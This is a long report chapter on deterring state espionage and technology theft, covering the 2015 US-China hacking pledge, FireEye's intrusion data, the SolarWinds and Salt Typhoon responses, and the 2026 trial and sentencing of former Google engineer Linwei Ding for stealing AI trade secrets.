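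Taylor advises governments to "lean into" intelligence operations, since the diplomatic risks are smaller than they fear. The advice is sensible for a state that spies, and it implies that the states it spies on have done little to discourage it. These cases don't show that punishment fails, because in most of them the target barely tried it. Taylor attributes the mild responses partly to the tolerance that the United States, Russia, China and Britain show for one another's spying, and the formal model of tolerated thresholds predicts similar behaviour between states that value good relations.

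The study also cannot count operations that nobody attempted. States may seldom kill people on foreign soil or bug foreign leaders because they expect a strong reaction. If so, the threat of punishment is working where it is most credible. But deterrence clearly failed at least once. Russian agents murdered Alexander Litvinenko in London in 2006, which significantly damaged Britain's relations with Russia, yet in 2018 Russia tried to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, in England. About 30 countries then expelled nearly 150 Russian officials, a much stronger response than the one to Litvinenko's murder.

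### Technology theft as ordinary spying

Governments have mostly responded to stolen technology as they respond to stolen state secrets, by expelling diplomats and jailing agents. The expulsions of 1971 and 1983 were unusually large, but expulsion was the usual response. Xu Yanjun was unusual in being extradited and tried, but like many other spies he went home in a prisoner exchange. Taylor also points to the tolerance between the United States and France over economic espionage in the 1990s, and to three decades of muted American responses to Chinese intelligence operations before 2014.

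Only two of Taylor's 26 serious cases stand out as technology theft: the American indictments of a Chinese military hacking unit in 2014 and of officers from the Jiangsu state security bureau in 2018. Both significantly damaged relations, but so did China's theft of US government personnel records, a much more traditional intelligence target, revealed in 2015. These few cases do not show that Washington treated technology theft as worse than other large-scale spying, though it was already trying to persuade China to accept a ban on spying for commercial gain.

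Some legal scholars think the rules should not allow such theft. Lubin recognises only two legitimate purposes for peacetime espionage, protecting national security and promoting international stability and cooperation, and considers spying to advance corporate interests an abuse. Terry notes that some lawyers who accept traditional espionage want new rules against cyber espionage, to which Western countries seem to feel more vulnerable.

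Lubin's distinction depends on who benefits, which is often hard to establish. Line X supplied both Soviet weapons programmes and civilian factories, and France justified its expulsions by accusing Soviet officials of searching for technology "particularly in the military area". A stolen AI model could likewise serve both an army and a commercial laboratory. A government that punished only commercial theft would first have to find out who was using the model.

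## Commercial hacking and the 2015 agreement between the United States and China

Expulsion works only against spies who live in the country they spy on. Hackers can stay in their own country, so the United States needed other threats to stop China from stealing technology over the internet. Between 2013 and 2015 it first exposed hackers, then charged them, and then prepared sanctions. In September 2015 China's president, Xi Jinping, promised that his government would not hack for commercial gain. Recorded intrusions fell steeply over these years, but analysts still disagree about how much the threats contributed.

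### From exposure to a pledge

The US government handled Chinese hacking mostly in private until 2010, when Google announced that hackers in China had stolen from it. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2021), the United States eventually alleged that Chinese hackers had taken intellectual property worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

In February 2013 the American security company Mandiant published a report on a hacking group it called APT1, which had stolen from companies for years. Mandiant linked the group to Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military. China's Foreign Ministry called the accusation "irresponsible and unprofessional", while leaders of both congressional intelligence committees endorsed the findings. In testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2015), FireEye, which had bought Mandiant, placed the unit within a department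 of the PLA's General Staff.

President Obama prepared to raise the issue with Xi at a summit that June. Around the same time, Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents about American surveillance. According to FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016), the leaks drew attention to American spying and weakened Washington's position. Chinese state media accused the United States of hypocrisy.

In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five PLA officers with hacking American firms, the first time it had charged a foreign government's personnel with hacking for commercial gain. The officers were in China and unlikely to stand trial, and many Americans doubted the charges would have any effect. That August the department charged Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, over the theft of technology for American military aircraft, and he later pleaded guilty.

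An executive order of April 2015 allowed officials to freeze the American assets of companies as well as individuals involved in hacking that seriously threatened the country's security or economy, including the theft of trade secrets. By the end of August, newspapers were reporting that the administration was preparing sanctions against Chinese companies and individuals. A week before Xi's state visit, Obama told business leaders that the planned measures would show that this was "not just a matter of us being mildly upset".

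On 25 September the two presidents announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage. The administration did not impose the sanctions it had been preparing.

This threat came closer than most to meeting the conditions for credibility set out earlier. Washington made a fairly narrow demand, threatened sanctions that would hurt Chinese companies, and withheld them once Xi agreed. Xi's visit also gave China a deadline, since he presumably did not want sanctions to overshadow it.

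The demand was narrow partly because the United States wanted to keep spying. The Diplomat (2018) points out that the wording exempted a wide range of espionage, including work American agencies wanted to continue. Under the agreement, either country could still steal the other's military plans or government records. The word "knowingly" also let a government claim not to know about hackers it had not ordered to act.

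Even so, no Chinese leader had previously accepted the American distinction between commercial hacking and hacking for national security, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The leaders of the G20 group of large economies endorsed a similar rule later in 2015. CNAS's *Careful what you wish for* (2018) adds that China made a parallel commitment to Australia in April 2017.

### What FireEye measured

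The most detailed evidence of what happened next comes from FireEye's June 2016 study. The company reviewed activity since early 2013 by 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. It drew on its investigations of breaches, the networks it monitored for customers and data from its security products. FireEye counted 262 cases in which these groups had broken into a network, 182 at American organisations and 80 in 25 other countries.

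The monthly totals fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). These totals appear to count intrusions still under way, since there were only 262 intrusions in the whole period. An intrusion that lasted a year would then appear in twelve monthly totals, so the decline could reflect shorter intrusions as well as fewer new ones.

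FireEye dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. Activity dropped further shortly before Xi's visit, and FireEye thought China might have arranged this drop to avoid bad publicity. The Cipher Brief gives similar figures: more than 60 active operations in 2013, just over 30 by early 2015, around two dozen before the agreement and a handful afterwards. It concludes that the agreement locked in a trend that had begun years earlier.

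These counts have serious gaps because FireEye could see only what its customers, products and investigations revealed. The blog emptywheel objected that the study did not show which kinds of intrusion had declined, and that the figures for recent months might rise as more victims discovered old break-ins. Late discovery is a better explanation for a drop in the final months than for a fall that began two years before publication, though a state hacker can stay hidden for longer than two years.

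Other evidence suggests that much of the decline was real. FireEye made money from fighting hackers, so it had little commercial reason to announce that the best-known ones were less active. It also cut its 2016 revenue forecast from at least $780 million to at most $728 million, according to International Business Times' *Decline in Chinese hacking causes cybersecurity firm FireEye to slash jobs*. The company said that its investigations had become smaller and shorter, although a change in the kinds of attack its customers faced could also explain that. *Chinese Curb Cyberattacks on U.S. Interests, Report Finds* (Sanger, 2016) reported that American intelligence officials largely agreed with FireEye's conclusions. But a senior official told reporters that the administration was not ready to say China was fully complying.

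Some groups kept hacking companies after the agreement. In April and May 2016, three of them broke into four companies that made semiconductors or the chemicals used in them, though FireEye did not see them take any data. Another group spent months inside an American technology company's network and collected files about navigation software, probably to steal them. Navigation software has both military and commercial uses, so FireEye could not tell from this intrusion alone whether it broke the pledge.

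### Three explanations for the decline

The first explanation is that American pressure worked. NDTV reported that Kevin Mandia, Mandiant's founder and by then a senior figure at FireEye, credited several causes, including the threat of sanctions. A pledge made in September 2015 cannot explain a decline that began in 2014, but the criminal charges might, because the Justice Department announced them that May, shortly before it started.

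The second is that Xi was bringing the military under tighter control for his own reasons. In February 2014 he took personal charge of a new internet security body. His anti-corruption campaign targeted people who used state resources for private ends, which would include army hackers who sold stolen secrets on the side. At the end of 2015 he moved the army's cyber units into a new branch, the Strategic Support Force. These reforms also overlapped with the decline.

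The third explanation is that the theft moved to units that were harder to detect. The Council on Foreign Relations reported that the Ministry of State Security had taken over much of the industrial espionage from the PLA, and that its hackers chose their targets more carefully and hid their work better. It argued that the damage to the American economy was a better measure than the number of attacks. The Strategist likewise reports that the PLA's hackers turned to military tasks while the ministry exploited ambiguities in the agreement.

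These explanations can all be partly true. Mandiant had embarrassed the army by showing how easily outsiders could trace its hackers, which may have given Xi another reason to discipline them. But each explanation predicts a different pattern:

| Explanation | Which hacking should have fallen most | What should have followed |
|---|---|---|
| American threats | Commercial theft from American firms | Theft returns as the threat fades |
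| Military reorganisation | Hacking by army units, in any country | The army resumes hacking under its new command |
| Move to quieter units | Intrusions that are easy to detect | Investigators find more of the missing intrusions later, and losses stay high |

FireEye's evidence is mixed. It found a decline in the United States and 25 other countries, which fits the reorganisation better than a response to American threats alone. But one group apparently stopped hacking American organisations while continuing to hack targets in Taiwan, India and Japan, which looks more like a response to American pressure. It still used hacked American servers for those operations. Another group kept attacking chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States from mid-2014 to June 2016 without changing its tools. FireEye saw no coordinated change across the groups, so they were probably not all following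 one order from Beijing.

Security companies could help narrow this down by recording when each intrusion began, which unit was responsible and what type of information the hackers wanted. They could then compare intrusions at American firms with those at similar firms in countries that had not threatened China. A leak or a defector could resolve more of the uncertainty by revealing what Chinese hacking units were told in 2014 and 2015.

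On the public evidence, pressure probably explains the drop just before the state visit better than it explains the longer decline. The reorganisation was already changing who did the hacking and for whom, and would have reduced the army's commercial theft somewhat even without the agreement.

### The return of commercial theft

According to *China backed off from hacking U.S. companies* (Johnson, 2018), Chinese state hackers were again breaking into American companies by June 2018, after a lull of several years. Their targets included firms working on biomedicine, robotics, cloud computing and artificial intelligence. Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, said the activity was accelerating.

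Experts disagreed about whether the agreement had failed. In July 2018 James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, said that most people thought it was holding (Mitchell 2018, *CSIS' Lewis*). The same month William Evanina, the head of American counterintelligence, told reporters that the agreement had produced a "lull" but had not stopped the theft (Defense One 2018). They may have disagreed partly about which hackers to count. Lewis was watching the PLA for signs that the deal had broken down, but the ministry had taken over much of the hacking.

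Lewis also warned that the growing trade war could destroy the agreement. The United States began imposing tariffs on a broad range of Chinese goods that July, partly in response to what it considered unfair technology practices. By the earlier inequality, a government that expects penalties anyway has less reason to give up theft. Commercial hacking had already picked up by then, so the tariffs cannot have caused its return, but they may have made it harder to reverse. The Council on Foreign Relations thought that without significant pushback, China would probably believe it had reached a new equilibrium with Washington. Its later report, *A New Old Threat*, called for a multinational coalition to combat the theft.

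The United States mostly responded with criminal charges. In December 2018 it charged two hackers from a group called APT10, which allegedly worked for the Ministry of State Security, with stealing companies' intellectual property and personnel data from the US Navy. In 2020 prosecutors charged members of the PLA with stealing the personal data of 145 million Americans from the credit agency Equifax. Later that year they charged members of another group, APT41, whose more than 100 victims included foreign governments as well as companies. These cases went beyond the commercial theft that Xi had promised to stop.

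### What counts as commercial gain

China might have thought it could continue much of this theft without breaking its promise. The pledge, as quoted by The Hill, covered theft meant to give "competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". Made in China 2025, a ten-year industrial plan, directed state bodies and private companies to acquire technologies that the economy needed, such as semiconductor manufacturing and aircraft engines. Beijing could argue that stealing for this plan served the nation rather than any particular company.

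On an ordinary reading, that argument is weak. A manufacturer that receives a stolen engine design gains an advantage over its competitors even if the state owns it and approved the theft. But Washington would have to prove what the thieves intended, and the same design might also help the air force. CNAS calls this ambiguity a "grey zone". The two governments had not agreed on a neutral body to decide what the pledge covered, so each could interpret it in its own favour.

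FireEye had trouble measuring compliance with the 2015 pledge. Investigators can often see which files a hacker copied, but compliance depended on how those files were used afterwards. A similar promise about AI would be especially hard to check if a frontier model were stolen, because the same copy could run a commercial chatbot and analyse satellite images for an intelligence agency.

### Partial success and mixed signals

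A British government analyst, writing under a pen name in 2022, judged the whole American campaign up to 2020 a partial success at most. The analyst accepted that hacking of private companies fell significantly around the time of the agreement, but thought this was probably because China had reorganised its hacking units. In the analyst's view, sanctions, criminal charges and diplomacy had probably influenced which targets Chinese hackers chose and how carefully they hid, but no available data showed that these measures had prevented espionage. The analyst preferred trying to steer espionage to trying to stop it.

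On this account, the result was modest partly because Washington did not make clear what it objected to. Chinese hackers had stolen the records of millions of federal employees from the US Office of Personnel Management. In 2015 the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, said that "you have to kind of salute the Chinese" for the theft, and that American spies would not have hesitated to do the same. His remarks were consistent with accepting ordinary espionage while opposing commercial theft, but White House officials and members of Congress called for retaliation.

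The later charges confused matters further. American intelligence agencies had treated the bulk theft of personal data, which China probably used to identify American spies, as ordinary intelligence gathering. But Attorney General William Barr condemned it in the same terms as the theft of trade secrets. Chinese officials could conclude that the United States objected to all their spying and had never meant to tolerate any of it.

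Soesanto offers a possible explanation for this. Police try to deter all crimes, and prosecutors think in much the same way. Hacking a government office is as illegal under American law as hacking a manufacturer. Diplomats who want to stop one type of espionage, however, have to tolerate other types, at least tacitly. During the Obama administration, prosecutors and diplomats both concentrated on commercial theft, but prosecutors later brought a wider range of cases.

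It is uncertain how much the mixed signals mattered, because China's commercial theft had already resumed by the time American prosecutors brought the Navy and Equifax cases. Chinese leaders may simply have decided they could get away with it.

### Punishing Russia for SolarWinds

The United States blurred the line again when it responded to Russia's hack of SolarWinds, an American company whose products large organisations use to manage their networks. Hackers from Russia's SVR had hidden malicious code in the company's software updates, which gave them access to the networks of its customers, including US government agencies. American and British officials judged that the hackers were most likely collecting intelligence, not preparing to cause damage.

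In April 2021 President Biden nevertheless imposed sanctions on Russian government bodies and companies. The US Treasury cited the scope and scale of the operation and Russia's record of reckless and disruptive hacking. The British government called the operation malign behaviour and linked it to Russian interference in elections.

Thomas Rid, a scholar of attribution, said the sanctions left open how SolarWinds differed from the most sophisticated operations of the United States and its closest intelligence partners. Paul Kolbe, a former CIA officer, had written that the United States was engaged in the same type of operation "at an even grander scale". If Kolbe was right, Russia could dismiss the sanctions as punishment for being caught.

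J. Michael Daniel, a former White House official, defended singling out the operation on the grounds that its scale was disproportionate. Hackers who compromise a product used by thousands of organisations expose many that they have no interest in spying on. A government could reasonably object to that and still accept more selective espionage, if its own agencies were selective too. But the theft of federal personnel records had also been enormous, and Clapper had praised it. Russia and China could therefore infer little from scale alone about what the United States would punish.

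Like the closure of China's Houston consulate, the sanctions punished several actions at once, including election interference, so Russia could not tell which penalties it would have avoided by not hacking SolarWinds.

The United States says that it does not steal foreign companies' secrets to help its own firms compete, so it is less open to the charge of hypocrisy when it punishes the theft of AI technology for commercial advantage. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model to learn what the American military could do with it, the United States would be as open to that charge as it was over SolarWinds.

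### Salt Typhoon and the trade truce

Salt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state hackers, broke into American telephone companies' networks in an operation that became public in 2024. Their targets included Donald Trump and JD Vance, then candidates for president and vice president. Orion Policy Institute's *APT Profile* (2026) links the group to the Ministry of State Security. According to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, the intrusions may have exposed the phone data of nearly every American.

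This was mostly traditional espionage, though on an extraordinary scale, and the 2015 pledge did not cover it. Even so, the outgoing Biden administration froze the assets of one Chinese company involved, Sichuan Juxinhe, in January 2025. In an advisory that summer, the NSA and its partners linked Sichuan Juxinhe and two other companies to the activity and said the companies supplied both the ministry and the PLA.

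The United States then prepared sanctions against the ministry itself, but the Trump administration dropped the plan to protect the truce it had reached with China that autumn, according to NDTV's *US Halted Plans To Sanction Chinese Spy Agency To Maintain Trade Truce* (2025), which cited a Financial Times article. The administration also decided against major new export controls on China at the time. Axios' *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda* (2025) described China as both America's biggest adversary in cyberspace and the country with the most economic leverage over it.

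In bin Oslan and Johnson's model of tolerated spying, a government ignores more espionage when it gains more from good relations, and this looks like an example. In 2015, the prospect of a summit put pressure on Xi, who stood to lose a successful visit. By December 2025, the United States had more to lose from a confrontation than it had then, because China had shown it could restrict rare earth exports.

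Washington prepared a punishment for the ministry and then withdrew it to protect trade. If it had instead held back because it accepted this kind of espionage, its decision would have matched the distinction it drew in 2015. Just Security's *America's Cyber Retreat Is Undermining Indo-Pacific Security* argues that the withdrawal sent the wrong message to Beijing and to Asian allies who face the same hackers. The message probably extended beyond the hacking of telephone companies. A Chinese official considering a theft from an American AI laboratory could reasonably expect trade interests to restrain the response to that as well.

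Trump made the position less clear after meeting Xi in Beijing in May 2026. Asked whether they had discussed hacking, he said that Xi had raised American attacks on China, and added, "what they do, we do too". CSIS called this a significant public concession. Clapper had expressed a similar view in 2015, but made an exception for commercial theft. In its new cyber strategy, the administration promised to shape adversaries' behaviour, partly through offensive operations, but did not name China as a priority threat.

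American agencies have continued to disrupt Chinese hacking. In August 2026 they seized internet domains belonging to a Nanjing company that allegedly helped hackers target NASA, the Senate and the Federal Reserve, among others, from 2018 onwards, according to The Indian Express' *How China-linked hackers targeted NASA, Senate and US critical networks*. In October they seized seven domains used by Integrity Technology Group, the Beijing company whose network of hijacked devices the FBI had taken down in 2024. The Treasury had sanctioned the company in January 2025. But investigators found one of its hacking tools on a server in March 2026 and could still reach the login page of another that September, according to Zhang's (2026) *US Seizes 7 Domains Used by China-Linked Hackers to Target Critical Infrastructure*.

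Like the expulsions of Soviet officers during the Cold War, these operations can interrupt espionage without persuading anyone to give it up. Integrity Technology Group may have lost some customers because of the sanctions, but its tools remained in use.

Some members of Congress want a stronger response. A House investigation found that three Chinese state-owned telecommunications companies had kept equipment, data centre space and network connections in the United States despite earlier federal crackdowns (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds*). One company's network appeared on routes to servers used by Salt Typhoon, though that does not show that the company knew. Later in August, lawmakers from both parties asked Trump to bar Americans from supporting Chinese and Russian civilian intelligence agencies (The Straits Times, 2026, *US lawmakers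 urge Trump to ban Americans from aiding Chinese security agencies*). The request suggests that Americans could still legally do at least some business with the Ministry of State Security nearly two years after Salt Typhoon became public.

Trump and Xi met again in September 2026, shortly after American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying AI models. They extended the trade truce and agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

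## Prosecution and the case of Linwei Ding

Hackers who work from China seldom face prison in the United States, but an engineer who steals from an American laboratory usually lives near it, and the police can arrest them. The main law for such cases is the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which made the theft of trade secrets a federal crime. In January 2026 Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, became the first person convicted of economic espionage over AI. Seven months later a judge set aside the economic espionage convictions and sentenced Ding to just under a year in prison for theft of trade secrets.

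### Two offences in one Act

Section 1832 covers the lesser offence, *theft of trade secrets*. Prosecutors must prove that the information was a trade secret, meaning that it was valuable because others did not know it and that its owner took reasonable measures to protect it. They must also prove that the defendant knowingly took it, intended someone other than the owner to profit from it, and intended or knew that this would harm the owner. Each count carries up to 10 years in prison and a $250,000 fine.

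*Economic espionage*, under section 1831, carries up to 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or one of its agents or instrumentalities. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* (2026) explains that the Act defines an instrumentality as any entity "substantially owned, controlled, sponsored, commanded, managed, or dominated by a foreign government". A state-owned company qualifies, but a private Chinese start-up usually does not.

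Prosecutors do not have to show that the foreign government asked for the theft or received anything from it. Ding's lawyers argued otherwise in 2025, but Judge Vince Chhabria disagreed, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025). Chhabria added that the benefit to the foreign government could be reputational, strategic or tactical, whereas the lesser offence requires an economic benefit. This reading makes economic espionage a broad offence, but prosecutors still have to prove the thief's state of mind.

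### What Ding took from Google

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software that helped its data centres run AI programs efficiently. In May 2022 he began copying internal documents into the notes application on his company laptop, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025). He then converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

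The uploads continued for about a year and totaled 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages. Prosecutors said 105 of the documents contained trade secrets about Google's own AI chips, the machines built around them and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer.

Less than a month after the first upload, the head of a Beijing start-up called Rongshu offered Ding the job of chief technology officer, at about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and shares. Ding spent the following winter in China, where he met investors on Rongshu's behalf. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan, to build software for managing large groups of AI chips. He told investors that he was one of only ten people in the world who could replicate Google's system, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). He did not tell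 Google about either company.

Google's systems recorded file transfers, but its investigators did not discover Ding's year of uploads until December 2023. They became suspicious after he uploaded more files from China that month. He had arranged for a former intern to scan his badge at the office so he would appear to be at work. Ding told an investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his work at Google, and signed a statement that he had deleted his copies. Six days later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January. Google then learned that he had presented Zhisuan at an investors' conference, and searched his network activity logs. The FBI searched his home on 6 January, the day before the flight.

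Google's logs gave prosecutors a dated record of the theft but did not prevent it. The dates later also helped the defence.

### Why the judge set aside the espionage convictions

Prosecutors first charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of trade secret theft. In February 2025 they expanded the indictment to 14 counts, charging each of seven categories of trade secret once as theft and once as economic espionage. At trial, Ding's lawyers argued that the documents were not really secret, since more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of them. They also said that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell them. On 29 January 2026 the jury took three hours to convict him on every count.

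The evidence of a link to the Chinese government consisted largely of Zhisuan's plans. Ding's presentations cited national policies that encouraged AI development, and he applied to a talent programme in Shanghai, promising to help China reach the international level in computing power. A company memo discussed selling services to government agencies and universities. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding also intended to help two entities controlled by the Chinese government.

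But this evidence dated from the autumn of 2023, and the uploads had ended that spring. At a hearing in June 2026, prosecutors argued that a jury could still infer that Ding had planned to work with the state from the start, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. They also pointed out that he had downloaded the files to his own laptop in December 2023, when he was already seeking government customers. Chhabria replied that the theft was complete by then, and that prosecutors had never told the jury the download was a separate theft.

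On 29 June Chhabria upheld the theft convictions, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) reported. On 20 August he acquitted Ding of all seven counts of economic espionage. He found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding intended to give officials any secrets. By late 2023, he wrote, Ding had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026).

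Chhabria called this a rare trial in which the government won a conviction without enough evidence for one element of the crime, according to Miller (2026) in *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction*. Prosecutors can appeal such an acquittal, but they must show that a reasonable jury could have convicted on the evidence it heard.

The ruling is narrow. It would not protect an engineer who joined a talent programme or signed a contract with a state-owned company and then started copying files. But it makes economic espionage harder to prove against someone who steals first and seeks state backing later, and start-up founders often work in that order.

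### Twelve months less a day

The theft convictions alone could have meant a long sentence, but US sentencing guidelines tie the punishment for theft largely to the money the victim lost or the thief meant to take. Ding's lawyers asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that Google had lost nothing and that the recommended range was therefore zero to six months. They quoted Judge Chhabria's earlier finding that Ding never built a product from the documents and seemed incapable of getting his company started, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026).

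Prosecutors asked for 70 months, partly to deter others in Silicon Valley, while the probation office recommended at most six (Soha's *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc*). On 1 September Chhabria imposed 12 months less one day, followed by two years of supervised release. He found the recommended range did not reflect the seriousness of what he called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". He also said deterrence made a sentence without prison "hard to swallow" (Mint, citing KQED).

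News reports differ on the size of Ding's fine. KQED reported restitution of more than $189,000 and a fine of $25,000. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reported similar restitution but a fine of $2,500. Either fine is small for an engineer of Ding's experience.

The day missing from a full year may matter more to Ding, because a theft sentence of a year or more can count as an "aggravated felony" under US immigration law, which makes deportation very hard to avoid. Ding is a Chinese citizen with US permanent residence, and his lawyers said that he might be deported. He is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network.

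Basing prison sentences on financial loss works badly for AI trade secrets. Google still has its files and Ding's start-up failed, so the measurable damage was small. But an engineer deciding whether to steal thinks about the reward for success, and a sentence based on an earlier thief's failed business will seem light compared with that reward.

### What the next insider would learn

Ding's sentence was within the usual range for engineers who take secrets to a new venture. Peter Kisang Kim, who stole secrets from the chip company Broadcom and consulted them while working for a Chinese start-up, received eight months (U.S. Department of Justice, *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison*). Anthony Levandowski received 18 months for stealing from Google's self-driving car project (U.S. Department of Justice, *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*), but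 President Trump pardoned him before he served any of it.

Prison sentences are longer when the secrets are military or the buyer is a foreign state. Chenguang Gong, an engineer who took files on missile detection, received 46 months for a single count of theft, the U.S. Department of Justice announced. Walter Liew, a California engineer, got 15 years in 2014. Prosecutors said he had supplied Chinese state-owned companies with DuPont's method for making a white pigment, under contracts worth about $28 million. An engineer comparing these cases could reasonably conclude that starting a company with stolen secrets is much less risky than selling them to a state.

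Prison was only part of Ding's punishment. His lawyers said he would never again hold a position of trust at a technology company and that Zhisuan was defunct. They argued the publicity would deter others without a prison term. For a well-paid engineer who wants to stay in the United States, losing that career may well be a stronger deterrent than a few extra months in prison.

The case is less reassuring about the chance of getting caught. Ding copied files over his employer's network, uploaded more from China when he was supposed to be in California, and pitched his company in public. A more careful thief could copy less, memorise the most valuable ideas and leave the country before resigning. Even Ding, who had already resigned, was due to fly to Beijing the day after the FBI searched his home.

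Lyons (2026), in *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee*, said that the Justice Department brings 10 to 20 cases a year under the Act, against thousands of incidents. Lyons, a former CIA officer, co-founded the 2430 Group, which helps companies and universities counter economic espionage. If one thief in fifty goes to prison, a one-year sentence amounts to an expected week served, and the 70 months that prosecutors wanted for Ding amount to about six weeks. Lyons gave no source for the number of incidents. It presumably includes hacking from abroad, so an insider in California probably runs a higher risk of prison than one in fifty.

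Raising that risk further would require more companies to report thefts. According to Lyons, many stay silent because they fear retaliation in the Chinese market, investors may react badly, and they gain little from a prosecution that can take years. Lyons proposes giving companies that report state-sponsored theft a share of the resulting fines and forfeitures, and offering money or immigration benefits to people who expose theft from inside a talent programme or front company.

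The second proposal looks more promising for AI laboratories. A share of Ding's fine would have been worth almost nothing to Google, and the scheme might not have covered his theft, since no court found that a state had sponsored it. By contrast, a colleague who knows about a secret second job could alert investigators long before they find anything in the network logs.

### Charging people who will never stand trial

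Imprisoning an insider does little to the people abroad who wanted the secrets. American prosecutors can charge a foreign intelligence officer, but federal courts do not begin a trial without the defendant, so the charges can remain open for decades. The five Chinese army officers charged with hacking in 2014 have never appeared in court.

In a 2018 Lawfare article, *The Failure of the United States' Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy*, the legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Robert Williams concluded that charges against Chinese hackers had failed because they had not reduced the theft. American officials were reporting that it continued, and nearly all the hackers were out of reach. Goldsmith and Williams worried that repeated charges without stronger measures would advertise how little the United States could do.

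Garrett Hinck and Tim Maurer, then at the Carnegie Endowment, defended the practice on other grounds in *Persistent Enforcement* (2020). An indictment sets out evidence that prosecutors are prepared to test in court, which can make an accusation more believable. It can also support sanctions, help companies recognise the hackers' methods and show which kinds of spying a government considers unacceptable. Hinck and Maurer did not expect charges alone to stop state hacking.

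The two articles conflict less than their titles suggest because they measure different things. Charges may have contributed to the decline in Chinese hacking from 2014, but the December 2018 charges brought no new promise from Beijing. For AI theft, charges against people in China are therefore more useful as public evidence than as punishment.

### The officer who travelled to Belgium

A charge becomes much more serious if the defendant travels. The clearest example is Xu Yanjun, an officer in the Jiangsu bureau of China's Ministry of State Security. In 2017 he and his associates invited a GE Aviation engineer to give a talk at a university in Nanjing and paid the travel expenses. GE and the FBI learned of the approach, and the engineer agreed to help them. Xu then asked for technical details of GE's engine fan blades, which use a composite material that competitors had struggled to copy.

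The engineer sent documents that GE had approved for the purpose and arranged a meeting in Europe. Belgian police arrested Xu when he arrived, and in October 2018 Belgium extradited him to the United States, where he was the first Chinese intelligence officer brought for trial. The jury saw evidence from his phone and calendar, which gave the American public an unusually detailed account of how the ministry recruits foreign engineers.

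The operation depended on the company reporting the approach, the engineer cooperating, and Xu being willing to travel to a country that extradites suspects to the United States. These conditions will not often coincide, and Chinese services have presumably become more careful about such travel. Arrests abroad still happen occasionally. Canadian police arrested Su Bin, the businessman who helped steal aircraft designs, in 2014, and Italian police arrested the accused hacker Xu Zewei in Milan in July 2025.

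The risk of arrest while travelling restricts an individual officer, but it does less harm to the Chinese state, which got Xu back in a prisoner exchange. Prison can deter the engineer in California, and perhaps the officer who wants to travel to Europe, but deterring the government that employs the officer requires something other than the threat of prison.

### Putting state-backed companies on trial

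Prosecutors have also tried to punish the companies that receive stolen technology, but they have had little success against Chinese companies with state backing. A jury convicted the wind turbine maker Sinovel in 2018 of stealing control software from its American supplier, AMSC. According to Lyons, Sinovel had to pay $59 million, while AMSC lost more than $1 billion in market value, and Sinovel went on making turbines with the stolen software. In 2024 a federal judge acquitted the chipmaker Fujian Jinhua of economic espionage in a case over designs from the American company Micron.

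The longest case ended in July 2026. In 2012 the Justice Department had charged Pangang, a state-owned group, with obtaining the DuPont pigment technology from Walter Liew. Pangang was the first company owned by the Chinese government to be charged under the Act. Sidley recounts how Pangang disputed for years whether prosecutors had properly delivered the summons, then twice claimed the immunity that protects foreign states. It lost both claims. The trial began on 7 July, and within a week the government permanently dropped the charges without giving a reason.

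The litigation made later cases easier. Federal courts changed their rules on summoning foreign companies, partly because of Pangang's objections, and the appeals court held that state ownership alone does not give a company immunity. But a case that takes 14 years and ends without a verdict is unlikely to deter other companies, and a stolen AI model would probably be obsolete before such a trial began.

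Lyons wants Congress to extend the Act to companies that knowingly benefit from economic espionage. That would reach buyers who take no part in the theft, but prosecutors would still have to prove the espionage first, which they failed to do in Ding's case.

### The China Initiative and its cost

Prosecutors can also do harm by pursuing too many weak cases. In November 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative to prioritize Chinese economic espionage and related offences. It came to include cases against many academics accused of hiding from American grant agencies that they had Chinese jobs or funding, which is different from stealing secrets.

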